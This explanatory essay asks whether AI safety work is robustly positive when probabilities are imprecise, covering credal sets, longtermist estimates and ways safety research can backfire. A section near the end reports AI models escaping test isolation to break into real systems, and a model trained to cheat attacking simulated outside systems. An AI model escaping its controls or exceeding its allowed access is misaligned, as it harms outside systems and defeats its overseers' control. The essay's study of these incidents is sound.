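# Is reducing the risk of AI catastrophe robustly positive under imprecise credences?

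## What “robustly positive” means when probabilities are imprecise

AI catastrophe means human extinction, or the permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by artificial intelligence. Many people who care about the long-run future think that lowering its probability is better in expectation whatever else is uncertain, though they may disagree about how likely it is and which research would help. An action is better in expectation if it has a higher expected value, which is the sum of the values of the ways the future could go, each multiplied by its probability. But nobody has frequency data on the next million years, and a number of philosophers hold that an honest person would not assign a single probability to each possibility. If they are right, "better in expectation" needs a new definition, and AI safety work may or may not meet it.

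Suppose a foundation is deciding whether to fund a team's research on AI control, which means techniques for keeping AI systems from doing serious damage even when the systems have bad goals. The baseline is what the agent would do if not doing the safety work in question. Here, the foundation would keep the money and the researchers would carry on with their current work. The foundation's director has a single probability function, which assigns a probability to every possibility, and on this function the grant lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by six in ten million. Suppose also that a future without the catastrophe is worth ten million units more than a future with it (the unit is arbitrary, and the cost of the grant is negligible). The grant then has an expected value 6 units above the baseline, so under expected value theory she should make it. The same would be true if the gain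 were 0.006 units, because a single probability function makes any two options comparable, and the one with the higher expected value is better however small the difference.

The comparison does not favor inaction by default. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, asks only whether anyone has a reason to do the work rather than leave it undone. A director who finds no such reason does not therefore have a reason to refuse.

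### Sets of probability functions

The director then considers that control research might make AI companies complacent about the goals of the systems they build, in which case the grant could raise the risk. Her evidence does not rule out a probability function on which the grant raises it by four in ten million. She could average this function with her earlier one, or she could admit that her evidence is not enough to choose between them and keep both. If she keeps both, her beliefs are imprecise, and the set of probability functions that together represent them is called her credal set, or representor. Each member is an ordinary probability function, but she has no weights for how much each one counts.

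A detective story in Schoenfield (2012), *Chilling out on epistemic rationality*, illustrates this state of mind. Either Smith or Jones committed a crime. Of 103 eyewitnesses, 68 name Smith, and the gun was his, but he has an alibi. Jones left footprints at the scene and a fairly reliable lie detector points to him, but he has a clean record. The detective ends up no more confident in either man's guilt than in the other's. Then a 69th eyewitness names Smith. If the detective had been exactly fifty-fifty, this would have to tip her towards Smith. Schoenfield thinks the detective is perfectly reasonable not to be tipped. The detective's attitude therefore cannot have been fifty-fifty. It is well represented by a set of probability functions, some of which make Smith the likelier culprit and others Jones. The new testimony raises Smith's probability slightly in all of them, but some still make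 Jones likelier.

Greaves and Mogensen think that people who try to do good on a large scale are often in the detective's position. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves starts with cases that she considers harmless. Helping an old lady across the road delays strangers by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive and so changes history. But for any story in which helping her leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does, so the two cancel in expectation. In complex cluelessness, one has some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act tend to be better, other reasons to think that those of the alternative do, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is distributing bednets against malaria, which saves children but also affects population size, and people dispute both the direction of that effect and whether it is good.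 The reasons on the two sides don't mirror each other, so we can't assume that they cancel. Greaves explores the idea that a rational agent keeps every probability function that the evidence supports as well as any other. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, adopts this model because precise probabilities would "radically understate the depth of our uncertainty". He points out that a shift of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point in the chance of extinction can decide an expected value calculation, and nobody can estimate shifts that finely. He also doubts that efforts to prevent near-term extinction, including work on AI, will turn out to be rationally required, since there is so little evidence that they achieve their aims. Greaves is more hesitant about the diagnosis. She notes that choosing a job or a degree course has the same structure, yet few people feel clueless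 about that.

To decide how wide the set should be, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, follow the philosopher James Joyce in including every probability function compatible with the evidence, but they concede that it is hard to say what compatibility means. Mogensen says he cannot prove that a rational agent's credal set must be wide enough to support his conclusions, and that his case rests largely on intuition. The director's two functions are therefore an assumption for now. Most of the disagreement is about whether the real evidence on AI safety is compatible with a function on which a given project does harm.

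### Better, worse and indeterminate

With two functions in play the director has two numbers for each option. Call the functions optimistic and pessimistic.

| Option | Gain over baseline, optimistic function | Gain over baseline, pessimistic function |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Grant | +6 | −4 |
| Grant with a sure benefit of 1 | +7 | −3 |
| Sure benefit of 1 alone | +1 | +1 |

Mogensen and DiGiovanni both count one option as better than another only if its expected value is higher under every member of the credal set. The grant's expected value is higher than the baseline's under some members and lower under others, so neither option counts as better. They aren't equally good either, since that would require equal expected values under every member. The comparison is therefore indeterminate.

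The usual rule for what the director may do is maximality, which permits an option unless some available option is better on every probability function in the credal set. No option is better than the grant or the baseline on every function, so she may choose either. Mogensen defends maximality only as a rule that nobody is in a position to reject. Greaves considers two alternatives. A restrictive rule forbids any option that an alternative beats on even one function, which would forbid all the director's options. A supervaluational rule makes it indeterminate whether she may fund the team, and Greaves finds that this comes closest to the discomfort people feel in such cases.

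A small improvement shows the difference between indifference and indeterminacy. Suppose the team's work will also repair a piece of hospital software, worth 1 unit all things considered under every function. If the grant and the baseline had been exactly equal, this extra unit would make the grant better. Instead, the figures become +7 and −3. The improved grant is better than the original by 1 unit on both functions, but its comparison with the baseline is still indeterminate. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. The detective's 69th witness is an example of the same thing, with evidence in place of value.

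With a benefit of 2 or 3 units, the grant would still be worse than the baseline under the pessimistic function, and with 5 it would be better under every function. At exactly 4 units, where the figures are +10 and 0, the literature disagrees about whether the grant beats the baseline. Kollin and colleagues, including DiGiovanni, count an option as better if it is no worse under any function in the set and strictly better under at least one. By that definition, the sweetened grant beats the baseline, and refusing it is impermissible under maximality. By the definition in Mogensen's paper and DiGiovanni's own essay, the grant does not beat the baseline, because the two tie under the pessimistic function. The difference matters only when some function in the set gives an exact tie. "Robustly positive" follows the stricter definition, so an option is robustly positive if it has higher expected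 value than the baseline under every probability function in the credal set.

Quite large benefits can disappear in this way. Kollin and colleagues put numbers on Mogensen's example of a choice between a charity that distributes bednets and one that grants wishes to critically ill children. The bednets are worth 10 units to one child, and the wish is worth 1 unit to another. The rest of the future is worth −100 if resources run out and +50 if they don't. The probability that they run out is 0.3 if the money goes to the wish, and anything from 0.3 to 0.8 if it goes to the bednets. The wish then has an expected value of 6 on every probability function, while the bednets range from 15 down to −60. A rise of six percentage points in the chance of depletion cancels the bednets' advantage of 9 units.

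A natural defence of safety work is that people trying to reduce a risk must do at least slightly better than chance, even if nobody can trace the long-run effects of a grant. This is enough if the starting probability of success is exactly 0.5, but it may not be if that probability is imprecise. Suppose a project will either lower or raise the risk by the same amount, and the probability that it lowers the risk ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 across the director's credal set. Evidence that safety researchers have decent judgement might raise every probability by 0.05, making the range 0.35 to 0.75. The director is then more confident in the project than she was, but it is still harmful in expectation on some of her probability functions. The defender may mean something stronger, that every reasonable function puts the probability above 0.5. That would make the project robustly positive in this simplified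 case, but it needs a separate argument because it assumes the conclusion the defence is meant to support.

### What the phrase does not mean

"Robustly positive" is a claim about expected value, and it is easily confused with "probably positive". Greaves separates the question of whether an act has higher expected value from the question of whether it in fact has better consequences. A grant with a 90 per cent chance of gaining 1 unit and a 10 per cent chance of losing 20 will probably do good, but its expected value is −1.1. Greaves also argues that nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that any act will turn out better than its alternative, because its countless untraceable effects behave like a random walk and drift away from zero instead of cancelling. When those effects are symmetrical, they add nothing to the expected value. So a robustly positive grant might have only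 slightly more than an even chance of leaving the world better off.

A grant can be positive on a best guess without being robustly positive. If the director gives her two functions equal weight, the grant's expected value is +1, and any weight above 0.4 on the optimistic function makes it positive. Elga's *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* defends precise probabilities, and on a view like his she needs a single estimate of this kind. DiGiovanni objects that choosing the weights brings back the arbitrary precision that the set was meant to avoid. Either way, the average can be positive even if some functions in the set give a loss.

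Robustness also differs from low variance. Variance measures how widely outcomes spread under a single probability function, while robustness depends on whether the expected values under different functions have the same sign. A bet that wins 100 or loses 80 on the toss of a coin known to be fair has high variance, but its expected value is +10 under every function. A project with only tiny effects can have almost no variance and still have an expected value that is positive under some functions and negative under others.

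"Robust" also has a looser use in the literature. DiGiovanni, in *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, calls an intervention robust to the extent that the case for it does not depend on unusually hard-to-estimate factors. Robustness in this sense comes in degrees, unlike being better under every member of a credal set.

### Robustly positive and still no better

DiGiovanni shows that a robustly positive option need not be better than one that isn't, and the table contains an example. Suppose the director can make the grant, pay for the hospital repair alone (the sure benefit of 1), or do neither. Only the repair is robustly positive, but it is 5 units worse than the grant on the optimistic function and 5 units better on the pessimistic one, so neither is better than the other. Maximality permits both and forbids only the baseline, which the repair beats on every function. If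 the repair were not an option, maximality would permit both the baseline and the grant. Adding the repair rules out the baseline but not the grant, a pattern that Mogensen acknowledges as a feature of the rule.

So even if a safety project is not robustly positive, it doesn't follow that the director should prefer something that is. The same point affects the value of waiting. DiGiovanni imagines someone who could spend the coming years learning how to have a robustly positive effect, and who would otherwise take an action of indeterminate sign at the critical moment. With the figures above, that is a choice between the repair and the grant, so the learning is no better than doing nothing now.

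Other people's reactions can also stop a project from being robustly positive. Suppose a second safety project would gain 2 units on both functions if nobody else reacted to it, but its launch leads another funder, whom the director cannot influence, to drop the control grant. The grant was worth +6 on the optimistic function and −4 on the pessimistic, so the project's net effect is now −4 on the optimistic function and +6 on the pessimistic. The project is no longer robustly positive, even though the grant it displaced was not robustly positive either. The baseline therefore has to include what other people would have done without the project.

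### The sum over futures

So far the figures +6 and −4 have mostly been stipulated. To see where such figures come from, divide the long-run future into a list of possibilities, each with a value, fine enough that the project changes how likely they are without appreciably changing how good each one is. DiGiovanni uses attractor states for this purpose, conditions of the world that tend to persist once reached, such as extinction. The expected value of acting is the sum of each future's probability times its value, and so is the expected value of the baseline. Subtract one from the other:

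gain from acting = (Δp₁ × V₁) + (Δp₂ × V₂) + … + (Δpₙ × Vₙ), where Δp₁ + Δp₂ + … + Δpₙ = 0

Here Δp is the change that the project makes to a future's probability, and V is that future's value. The changes sum to zero because probabilities always sum to one. A project that lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe therefore raises the probability of other futures by the same total amount, and the gain depends on which futures become more likely.

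With only two futures on the list, catastrophe and safety, the formula reduces to the fall in the probability of catastrophe times the difference in value between safety and catastrophe. That is how the optimistic function gave +6: six in ten million times ten million. The pessimistic −4 could have arisen in any of these ways:

- The grant raises the probability of catastrophe by four in ten million.
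- The grant lowers it by four in ten million, as intended, but the future that follows is worth ten million units less than the catastrophe would have been.
- The grant lowers it by six in ten million, but raises the probability of an equally bad war by ten in ten million, so that the good future loses the remaining four.

A robust case for the grant has to address all of them. DiGiovanni sorts them under two conditions, crediting the framework to Anni Leskelä. Outcome robustness means that moving the target variable in the intended direction would make the world better. It fails if the future that replaces the catastrophe might be worse. DiGiovanni's example is that space settlement by humans might not be better than settlement by misaligned AI systems, whose goals are not the ones people wanted. Implementation robustness means that the action moves the target variable as intended and has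 no side effects that outweigh this. The grant would fail the first part of this condition if it made people complacent and so raised the risk, and the second part if it led to the war.

If both conditions hold under every member of the credal set, the project is robustly positive. They are not strictly necessary. DiGiovanni allows that side effects might be good on balance, and in principle a project could fail at its aim and still do good because the aim was mistaken, though few people would fund safety work on that basis. He thinks the more common error is to establish one condition and take the other for granted. Someone might argue at length that a catastrophe would be terrible and then assume that the project makes it less likely, or check that the project lowers the risk and overlook its other effects.

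The sum should also count the two kinds of AI catastrophe separately. Permanent loss of human control leaves AI systems directing the future, possibly with people still living in it. Human extinction might leave AI systems in charge, or nobody at all. These futures can differ in value, and a project that makes one less likely may do so by making the other more likely.

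## The argument that reducing extinction risk is uniquely robust

Greaves has suggested a way out of the trouble with bednets. An altruist could choose actions for their long-run effects from the start. She made the suggestion in a 2020 lecture, and the actions she recommended, as Friederich reports in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (2025), were attempts to reduce the risks of human extinction and of locked-in dystopias. The hope is that such projects escape the problem because their most important long-run effect is the one they aim at. Applied to extinction, the argument has four steps:

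1. Extinction and survival are both attractor states, so a change in which of them comes about makes a difference that lasts.
2. People can do things now that lower the probability of extinction.
3. The future that extinction would foreclose is very valuable in expectation.
4. No reasonable credal set is wide enough to contain a probability function on which the expected benefit disappears.

The first three claims would be enough for someone with a single probability function. The foundation's director has a set of functions, so she also needs the fourth.

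The fullest defence is Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), which also appears in the collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people face today. To establish it, Greaves and MacAskill have to show that some way of spending money on the far future does much more good than spending it on bednets. The director only wants to know whether making her grant is better than keeping the money, which is easier to show in one respect, because a small gain would be enough.

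### Why the effects would last

The effects of most actions become harder to predict the further ahead one looks, and they may shrink in expectation until only the near future matters. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis and accept that it is true of some decisions. To find exceptions, they picture every possible momentary condition of the world as a point in a space, and history as a path through it. Some regions of the space, which they call persistent states ("attractor states" in an earlier draft), are very hard to leave. If the path may soon enter one of two such regions, one much better than the other, and people can change the odds, then the effect of doing so will not wash out.

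Extinction would very likely be permanent, because humanity is very unlikely to evolve a second time. Greaves and MacAskill say that if humanity survives, it can expect to last a very long time despite the risks it faces. The argument depends on both claims. If humanity survived this century but was likely to die out in the next, preventing extinction now would gain it only a little time.

Their paper discusses AI separately, among attractor states that do not involve extinction. In one scenario, a highly capable AI system seizes power to pursue its own aims. In the other, an authoritarian ruler uses such a system to dominate the world and then hands control to it. Either regime could last as long as civilization does, because software can copy itself indefinitely and an AI ruler could monitor all of society. Both futures could contain vast populations, perhaps mostly of AI systems whose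 welfare matters.

Greaves and MacAskill can use this to answer people who doubt that extinction is so bad. On some views in population ethics, nobody is worse off if future people never exist, so their absence is no loss. But a large population exists with or without an AI takeover, and safety work aims to make its lives go better. Greaves and MacAskill think this reason for safety work holds even if civilization continuing would be bad overall. However, it is a reason to prevent a permanent loss of human control, and it supports preventing extinction only if the future after extinction would also be worse. It also assumes that a civilization under AI control would be worse than the one people would otherwise build, which is a question of outcome robustness.

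### The estimate for AI

Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the expected number of future lives is 10²⁴. They also try a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted one of 10¹⁴, which corresponds to ten billion lives per century for a million years on Earth. Their benchmark is bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, not counting long-run effects.

They say there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. In the two surveys they cite, the median respondent put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 5 per cent. They use a deliberately lower figure, a 0.1 per cent chance this century of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert the catastrophe in at least 1 per cent of the cases where it would otherwise happen. Multiplying the two gives a reduction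 in the risk of one in 100,000 for $1 billion, or one in a trillion for each $100. The table compares this with their figures for two other risks.

| Expected lives saved per $100 | If 10²⁴ lives are at stake | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening healthcare against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy work | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

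AI is the only one of the three that beats bednets in every column, but it also has the least evidence behind it. Nobody has observed how often spending a billion dollars averts an AI catastrophe, whereas astronomers can count the asteroids they have tracked. Greaves and MacAskill also say that their case depends on these problems being neglected. When they wrote, only one major foundation made AI risk a key focus, and it spent under $30 million a year. Further spending would probably achieve less per dollar as the field grew.

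Greaves and MacAskill's reply to someone with imprecise credences starts from a deliberately pessimistic case. Suppose only 10¹⁴ lives are at stake, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion removes 0.001 per cent of that risk. AI safety work then saves only 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bednets do. They consider this combination of beliefs unreasonable. They take no stand on whether credences may or must be imprecise, but they don't think any reasonable credal set contains a credence function with this result. They concede that this is less clear than the claim that nobody should hold such a function as a precise view.

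Even in the gloomy case, though, the grant would be expected to do a little good, so a director who held only that function should make it if the money would otherwise sit idle. If we read the reply as setting a minimum, it excludes functions on which the grant does harm as well as those on which it does too little good. But the gloomy case gives no reason to exclude the harmful ones, because it varies only the number of lives, the size of the risk and the proportion of the risk removed. None of these was allowed to fall below zero, so no choice of values could have made the spending harmful.

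To allow for harm, the calculation needs another input:

net reduction in risk = (q × a) − ((1 − q) × b)

Here q is the probability of catastrophe without the spending, a is the share of those catastrophes that the spending averts, and b is the share of otherwise safe futures in which the spending causes one. Greaves and MacAskill put q at 0.1 per cent and a at 1 per cent, and leave b out. The two terms are equal when b is about one in 100,000, so a billion dollars of safety work would raise the risk overall if b were slightly higher than that. With q at 10 per cent and a unchanged, b could be as high as about one in 900. People who think AI is very dangerous can therefore accept a larger b than people who think the danger is small.

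Greaves and MacAskill directly address harm from safety work only once, when they discuss the worry that unforeseeable effects cancel out. They say it would be "overly pessimistic to insist" that safety work is no more likely to succeed than to be counterproductive. But a critic with a credal set doesn't have to insist on this, because her objection needs only one credence function in the set on which the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit.

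### How long the benefit lasts

The claim that survival is an attractor state has critics. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) asks whether the difficulty of making a predictable difference to the distant future cancels out that future's importance. He compares spending $1 million on reducing existential risk with spending it on vitamin A supplements, which he values at 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (each equal to a year of life in full health).

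Three quantities do most of the work in his model. One is p, the amount by which the spending raises the probability that the world is in the better state. Another is r, the yearly rate of events that would wipe out the difference, such as a later extinction that makes it irrelevant whether humanity survived the earlier danger. The last is v, the value per year of being in the better state. If civilization never leaves Earth and v stays constant, the expected benefit is roughly

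p × v / r

because 1/r is the average time before such an event. If civilization spreads through space at a steady speed, v grows roughly with the cube of time, since the volume within reach does.

Tarsney chooses most of his values to be unfavourable to longtermism. For p, he calculates that $1 million buys about 20,000 hours of labour, or two trillionths of all the hours humanity will work in the next thousand years. He sets p at a hundredth of that fraction, 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. This amounts to assuming that humanity could shift the probability by one percentage point if it did nothing else for a thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI implies 10⁻⁸ for the same money, which is half a million times as large.

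Even with the low value of p, reducing risk beats vitamin A in the version with space settlement if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or a little over 1 per cent a century. But r could be higher. The most pessimistic academic estimate that Tarsney knows of is Martin Rees's even chance that humanity will not survive the century. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 0.0069 a year, about fifty times the threshold.

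Without space settlement, the condition is much harder to meet. Ten billion people in full health would make v equal to 10¹⁰ life years per year, and on the simple formula r would then have to be below one in 50 million a year. With Greaves and MacAskill's value of p, any r below 1 per cent a year would meet the condition, even Rees's figure. So the result depends heavily on p, the quantity with the least evidence behind it.

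David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) raises a related doubt. Friederich finds the paper persuasive and concludes that existential risk deserves priority only if one is confident that humanity is in a "time of perils", an unusual period in which people can hope to reduce the risk significantly and lastingly. Suppose that every century carries the same risk R of extinction, and that each century people survive is worth the same amount. The future is then worth (1 − R)/R centuries in expectation, which is 4 centuries if R is 20 per cent. Removing this century's risk entirely, but not the later risks, would raise that to 5 centuries. The gain is one century, and it would be the same if R were 2 per cent or 50 per cent. Someone who thinks that the risk is high and will stay high can't also expect humanity to survive for millions of years.

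The usual answer is that nobody can be sure the future is short. A 1 per cent chance that the annual extinction risk r is only one in a million adds 10,000 years to the expected length of the future, even if the remaining 99 per cent goes to Rees's figure, which alone gives only about 145. Similarly, Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 0.01 per cent chance of humanity filling the Milky Way adds at least 10³² lives to the expected total. To conclude that the stakes are low, a sceptic would need every function in her credal set to give such futures almost no probability.

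Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust if one simply maximizes expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Some people refuse to base decisions on such probabilities.

All these doubts concern the size of the benefit. A high r or a constant R lowers the value of survival, but neither can make it negative if each extra century is good. The doubts matter a great deal when choosing between AI safety and bednets, but a safety project that was robustly positive without them is still robustly positive.

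There are two exceptions. The first is when the money would otherwise have been put to good use. If the director would have bought bednets, each $100 she moves to AI safety means 0.024 fewer lives saved on the gloomy function, leaving aside the nets' own long-run effects. The second is when the coming centuries would be bad and only the later ones good, because a shorter future could then be bad overall.

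In Tarsney's model, the sign of the intervention's effect depends only on p. He notes that p, as a difference between two probabilities, can be negative, but adds that an agent will consider the intervention only if she judges p to be positive. The director may be unable to make that judgement, because p is positive on some of her probability functions and negative on others. The answer about size doesn't help her, because larger stakes magnify an increase in risk as much as a reduction.

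### Whether projects move the risk the right way

Mogensen sees little evidence that work on extinction risk achieves even its immediate aim, whereas the problem with bednets concerns the later effects of saving a child.

A project that could do no harm would be robustly positive if it had a small chance of success on every credence function. So showing that a project is not robustly positive takes more than a lack of evidence that it will succeed. There also has to be some reason to expect harm, and Friederich gives several.

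Friederich begins with a distinction that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. A cause is sensitive if small changes in the surrounding conditions would have prevented its effect, and insensitive if the effect would have followed under many different conditions. Flipping a light switch is an insensitive cause, because it turns on the lamp whatever the weather. Helping an old lady across the road is a sensitive cause of who is born, because that effect depends on countless other details. Friederich thinks that sensitive effects are usually of this harmless kind, while complex cluelessness typically comes from insensitive ones, as when a project dependably lowers a risk in one way and dependably raises it in another.

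His most detailed example is research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The research could affect warming in two opposite ways, neither of which requires an unlikely coincidence. The intended path is that the research shows the method is feasible, policy makers adopt it, aircraft or other means put aerosols into the stratosphere, and temperatures fall. But the research could make warming worse if policy makers who see geoengineering as an option try less hard to cut emissions.

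Bednets can also have systematic side effects, but researchers can look for them. Friederich cites the charity evaluator GiveWell, which examined four possible side effects, including insecticide resistance in mosquitoes, and found none likely to outweigh the benefits. By contrast, testing geoengineering could itself cause harm, because even a small trial might weaken the will to cut emissions.

Other attempts to reduce existential risk may also increase it. Cutting nuclear stockpiles reduces a country's capacity to retaliate, which may make a first strike more attractive to its enemy. Scientists who enhance pathogens to prepare for pandemics may cause a laboratory outbreak or help someone to build a bioweapon. Publicity about a neglected risk may give ideas to people who want to cause harm. Friederich's example for AI is a developer that tries to outcompete less careful rivals and so brings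 about advanced systems before anyone knows how to align them.

He does not conclude that such projects are bad, and he allows that there are plausibly excellent options for reducing existential risk if the risk is now unusually high, or if the coming decades will fix civilization's values for a very long time. He also allows that some options might be "no regrets" actions, free of this kind of uncertainty, though he finds it surprisingly hard to think of any. He claims that focusing on the long-run future does not by itself eliminate complex cluelessness. The director therefore cannot tell whether her grant meets the condition of implementation robustness just from knowing how much better survival is than extinction.

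Friederich's examples describe ways safety work could cause harm, but he does not estimate how strong these mechanisms are. The examples give us harms to weigh against the benefits, without showing that a reasonable person could expect the harm to be greater. Someone could accept every example and still think that, on any reasonable credence function, most safety work does more good than harm.

### Replies in defence of the argument

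A defender might first question the choice of examples. Greaves and MacAskill's case requires only one excellent option, and their estimate for AI is for carefully targeted spending, so they can agree that enhancing pathogens was a bad idea. Asteroid detection is a better example for them, because it's hard to see how searching the sky could make an impact more likely when looking for asteroids doesn't change their paths. Most of Friederich's cases, by contrast, depend on how other people react, whether they are generals, policy makers or would-be attackers.

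AI safety work resembles those cases more than it resembles astronomy, because AI companies and governments can change their plans in response to it. Even if a good option exists, the director must be able to identify it, and careful targeting assumes that she can.

Another reply is that a project aimed at extinction risk should affect it more strongly than a project that affects it by accident, so the intended effect should outweigh the side effects. This reply works well for unrelated side effects, but it is weaker when the harm comes from the same feature that makes the project effective, because the harm may then grow along with the benefit. For example, a more convincing geoengineering programme also gives policy makers more reason to relax about emissions, and a more widely heard warning also reaches more people who would respond to it in harmful ways.

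A defender could also point out, as Greaves and MacAskill do, that society could fund research into which interventions work, or save its money until a good one turns up. They say that this makes their case much stronger. It does if the research can be expected to settle the sign of an intervention's overall effect. But if the research can at most lead society to replace one project of indeterminate sign with another, or with a modest sure benefit, then, as DiGiovanni points out, the learning may be no better than doing nothing now.

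Finally, the defender can hold that credence functions on which a well-chosen safety project does harm in expectation are unreasonable. This is the most direct reply, and the argument needs it to be true. It isn't absurd, because the mere possibility of backfire does not oblige anyone to keep a function on which the expected harm outweighs the expected benefit. Similarly, the possibility that seat belts kill people does not oblige a driver to keep a function on which they kill more people than they save. But extensive accident records support the judgement about seat belts. For AI safety, Greaves and MacAskill rely on their judgement that success is likelier than harm, Mogensen relies on his intuition that the evidence permits a much wider range of views, and neither side has an argument that should persuade the other.

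So even if everyone agreed that survival is good and would last, the second step would remain in dispute. It is fairly easy to believe that people can lower the risk of extinction somehow, but the director needs her particular project to lower it on every probability function in her credal set.

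## Safety research that speeds up AI development or causes accidents

Technical safety work could raise the risk of an AI catastrophe in several ways. Methods that make AI systems behave well also make them easier to sell, and the extra money may bring powerful AI sooner. Safety organisations attract people who later work on making AI systems more capable. Testing a system for dangerous abilities can itself cause harm. Developers who think a system is safe may take more risks with it. There is some evidence for each of these effects, but it rarely shows how large the effect is.

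### Methods that make AI systems more useful

The best-known dispute is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and the developer trains the model to produce outputs they would rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He saw it as a first step towards harder alignment problems, because researchers learn more about how a basic technique fails once somebody has built it. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which by one estimate had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

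Christiano defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). A critic in the comments argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and that this had advanced capabilities research as much as an investment of about $10 billion. Christiano replied that ChatGPT impressed people because it was easy to use and they hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on examples of good dialogue instead would have had a very similar effect.

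Christiano and the critic disagreed less once it was clear that the critic was counting all investment in AI, which was roughly $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, at a guess. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT had added 2 to 5 per cent to that total. He guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought it forward by a few days. The critic thought the extra money was three to five times as harmful as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general AI. Neither had a clean experiment to settle the matter. Commenters compared two OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without, but they disagreed about how much better the first was, and OpenAI might also have changed the training data.

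Some researchers accept that their work advances capabilities, but say it is good on balance because it advances alignment more. *A note about differential technological development* argues that this doesn't follow, because safety research needs serial time. If some steps have to follow others, adding researchers later can't make up for lost years. Christiano, by contrast, expected most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers could study systems closer to being dangerous, so an early year would be worth less than a late one. He also thought that holding back useful methods would lead people to underestimate AI, and that progress would then be faster and more abrupt when they realised their mistake.

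Plans to automate alignment research face the same difficulty, because an AI assistant that can run safety experiments can probably run other machine learning experiments too. An early OpenAI plan was to build such an assistant to work on alignment. Critics complained that OpenAI had not explained how it would slow down capabilities research if necessary.

### Talent and publicity

Safety teams have also contributed directly to capabilities. Early work on scaling up language models at OpenAI was done partly by a safety team started by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. A colleague recalled, and Amodei confirmed, that the team wanted to forecast AI trends so that people would take both the team and safety seriously.

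Christiano's general defence is that safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, so they should account for a small part of its progress. That is a reasonable guess about an average project, but a poor guide to the few projects that produce an idea everyone else wants, and scaling turned out to matter enormously. We also can't tell from the story about Amodei's team how much sooner scaling happened because of their work, since other researchers might have done the same work a few months later.

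People who enter AI through safety may also make the companies they join more careful. A funder of training courses or public demonstrations of dangerous AI abilities has to estimate how many people will end up in capabilities research and how many of them would have gone there anyway.

### Tests that reach real systems

Developers test whether AI systems can break into computers so that they know which safeguards to use before release. In 2026 some of these tests led to real break-ins. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests in July in which the company's models got round the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests in an outside partner's environment.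 In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, from its own tests of an Anthropic model.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why such accidents are likely. Testers reduce a model's safeguards to measure everything it can do. The tasks encourage persistence and finding creative ways round obstacles, and testers run them thousands of times. If each run had a one in 10,000 chance of causing an accident, 10,000 independent runs would have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one.

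Accidents can also go unnoticed, so there may have been more than we know of. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations its models had entered, and neither had detected the activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

None of them came close to a catastrophe. A pessimist could still worry that people will lose control of a much more capable system while testing it. But without the tests, developers would have the same models and know less about them. OpenAI found that its models had already behaved in similar ways during training, so cancelling the tests would not have removed the danger.

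The accidents also made both companies more cautious. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and delayed some of its training runs. Anthropic paused its external cyber tests and some of its riskier training, and asked its partners to run tests without internet access by default and to monitor them continuously. Accidents that cause limited damage and lead to better precautions could lower the risk of catastrophe overall, though this is not a good reason to cause them deliberately.

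Some research can avoid the problem by simulating the outside world. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on tasks it could cheat on, then tested it in scenarios where another model simulated the result of every action. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack simulated outside systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment gave Anthropic evidence about a cause of dangerous behaviour without giving the model access to real systems.

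### False reassurance

Drivers may respond to safer cars by driving more dangerously. This is known as risk compensation, and Phil Trammell applies it to AI in *Notes on risk compensation*. In his model, other people do an amount S of safety work, and a developer then chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. The probability of survival is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer and survival is worth C + k, where k is how much better the developer thinks life without AI would be than a catastrophe. The developer therefore maximises

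e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

An extra unit of capability raises the value of survival by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the probability of survival by a proportion 1/S. The developer stops adding capability when these proportions are equal, at C = S − k, or deploys nothing if S is below k. In the table, k = 1. The last column assumes the developer gains nothing from capability above 1.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if C cannot exceed 1 |
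|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 90% |

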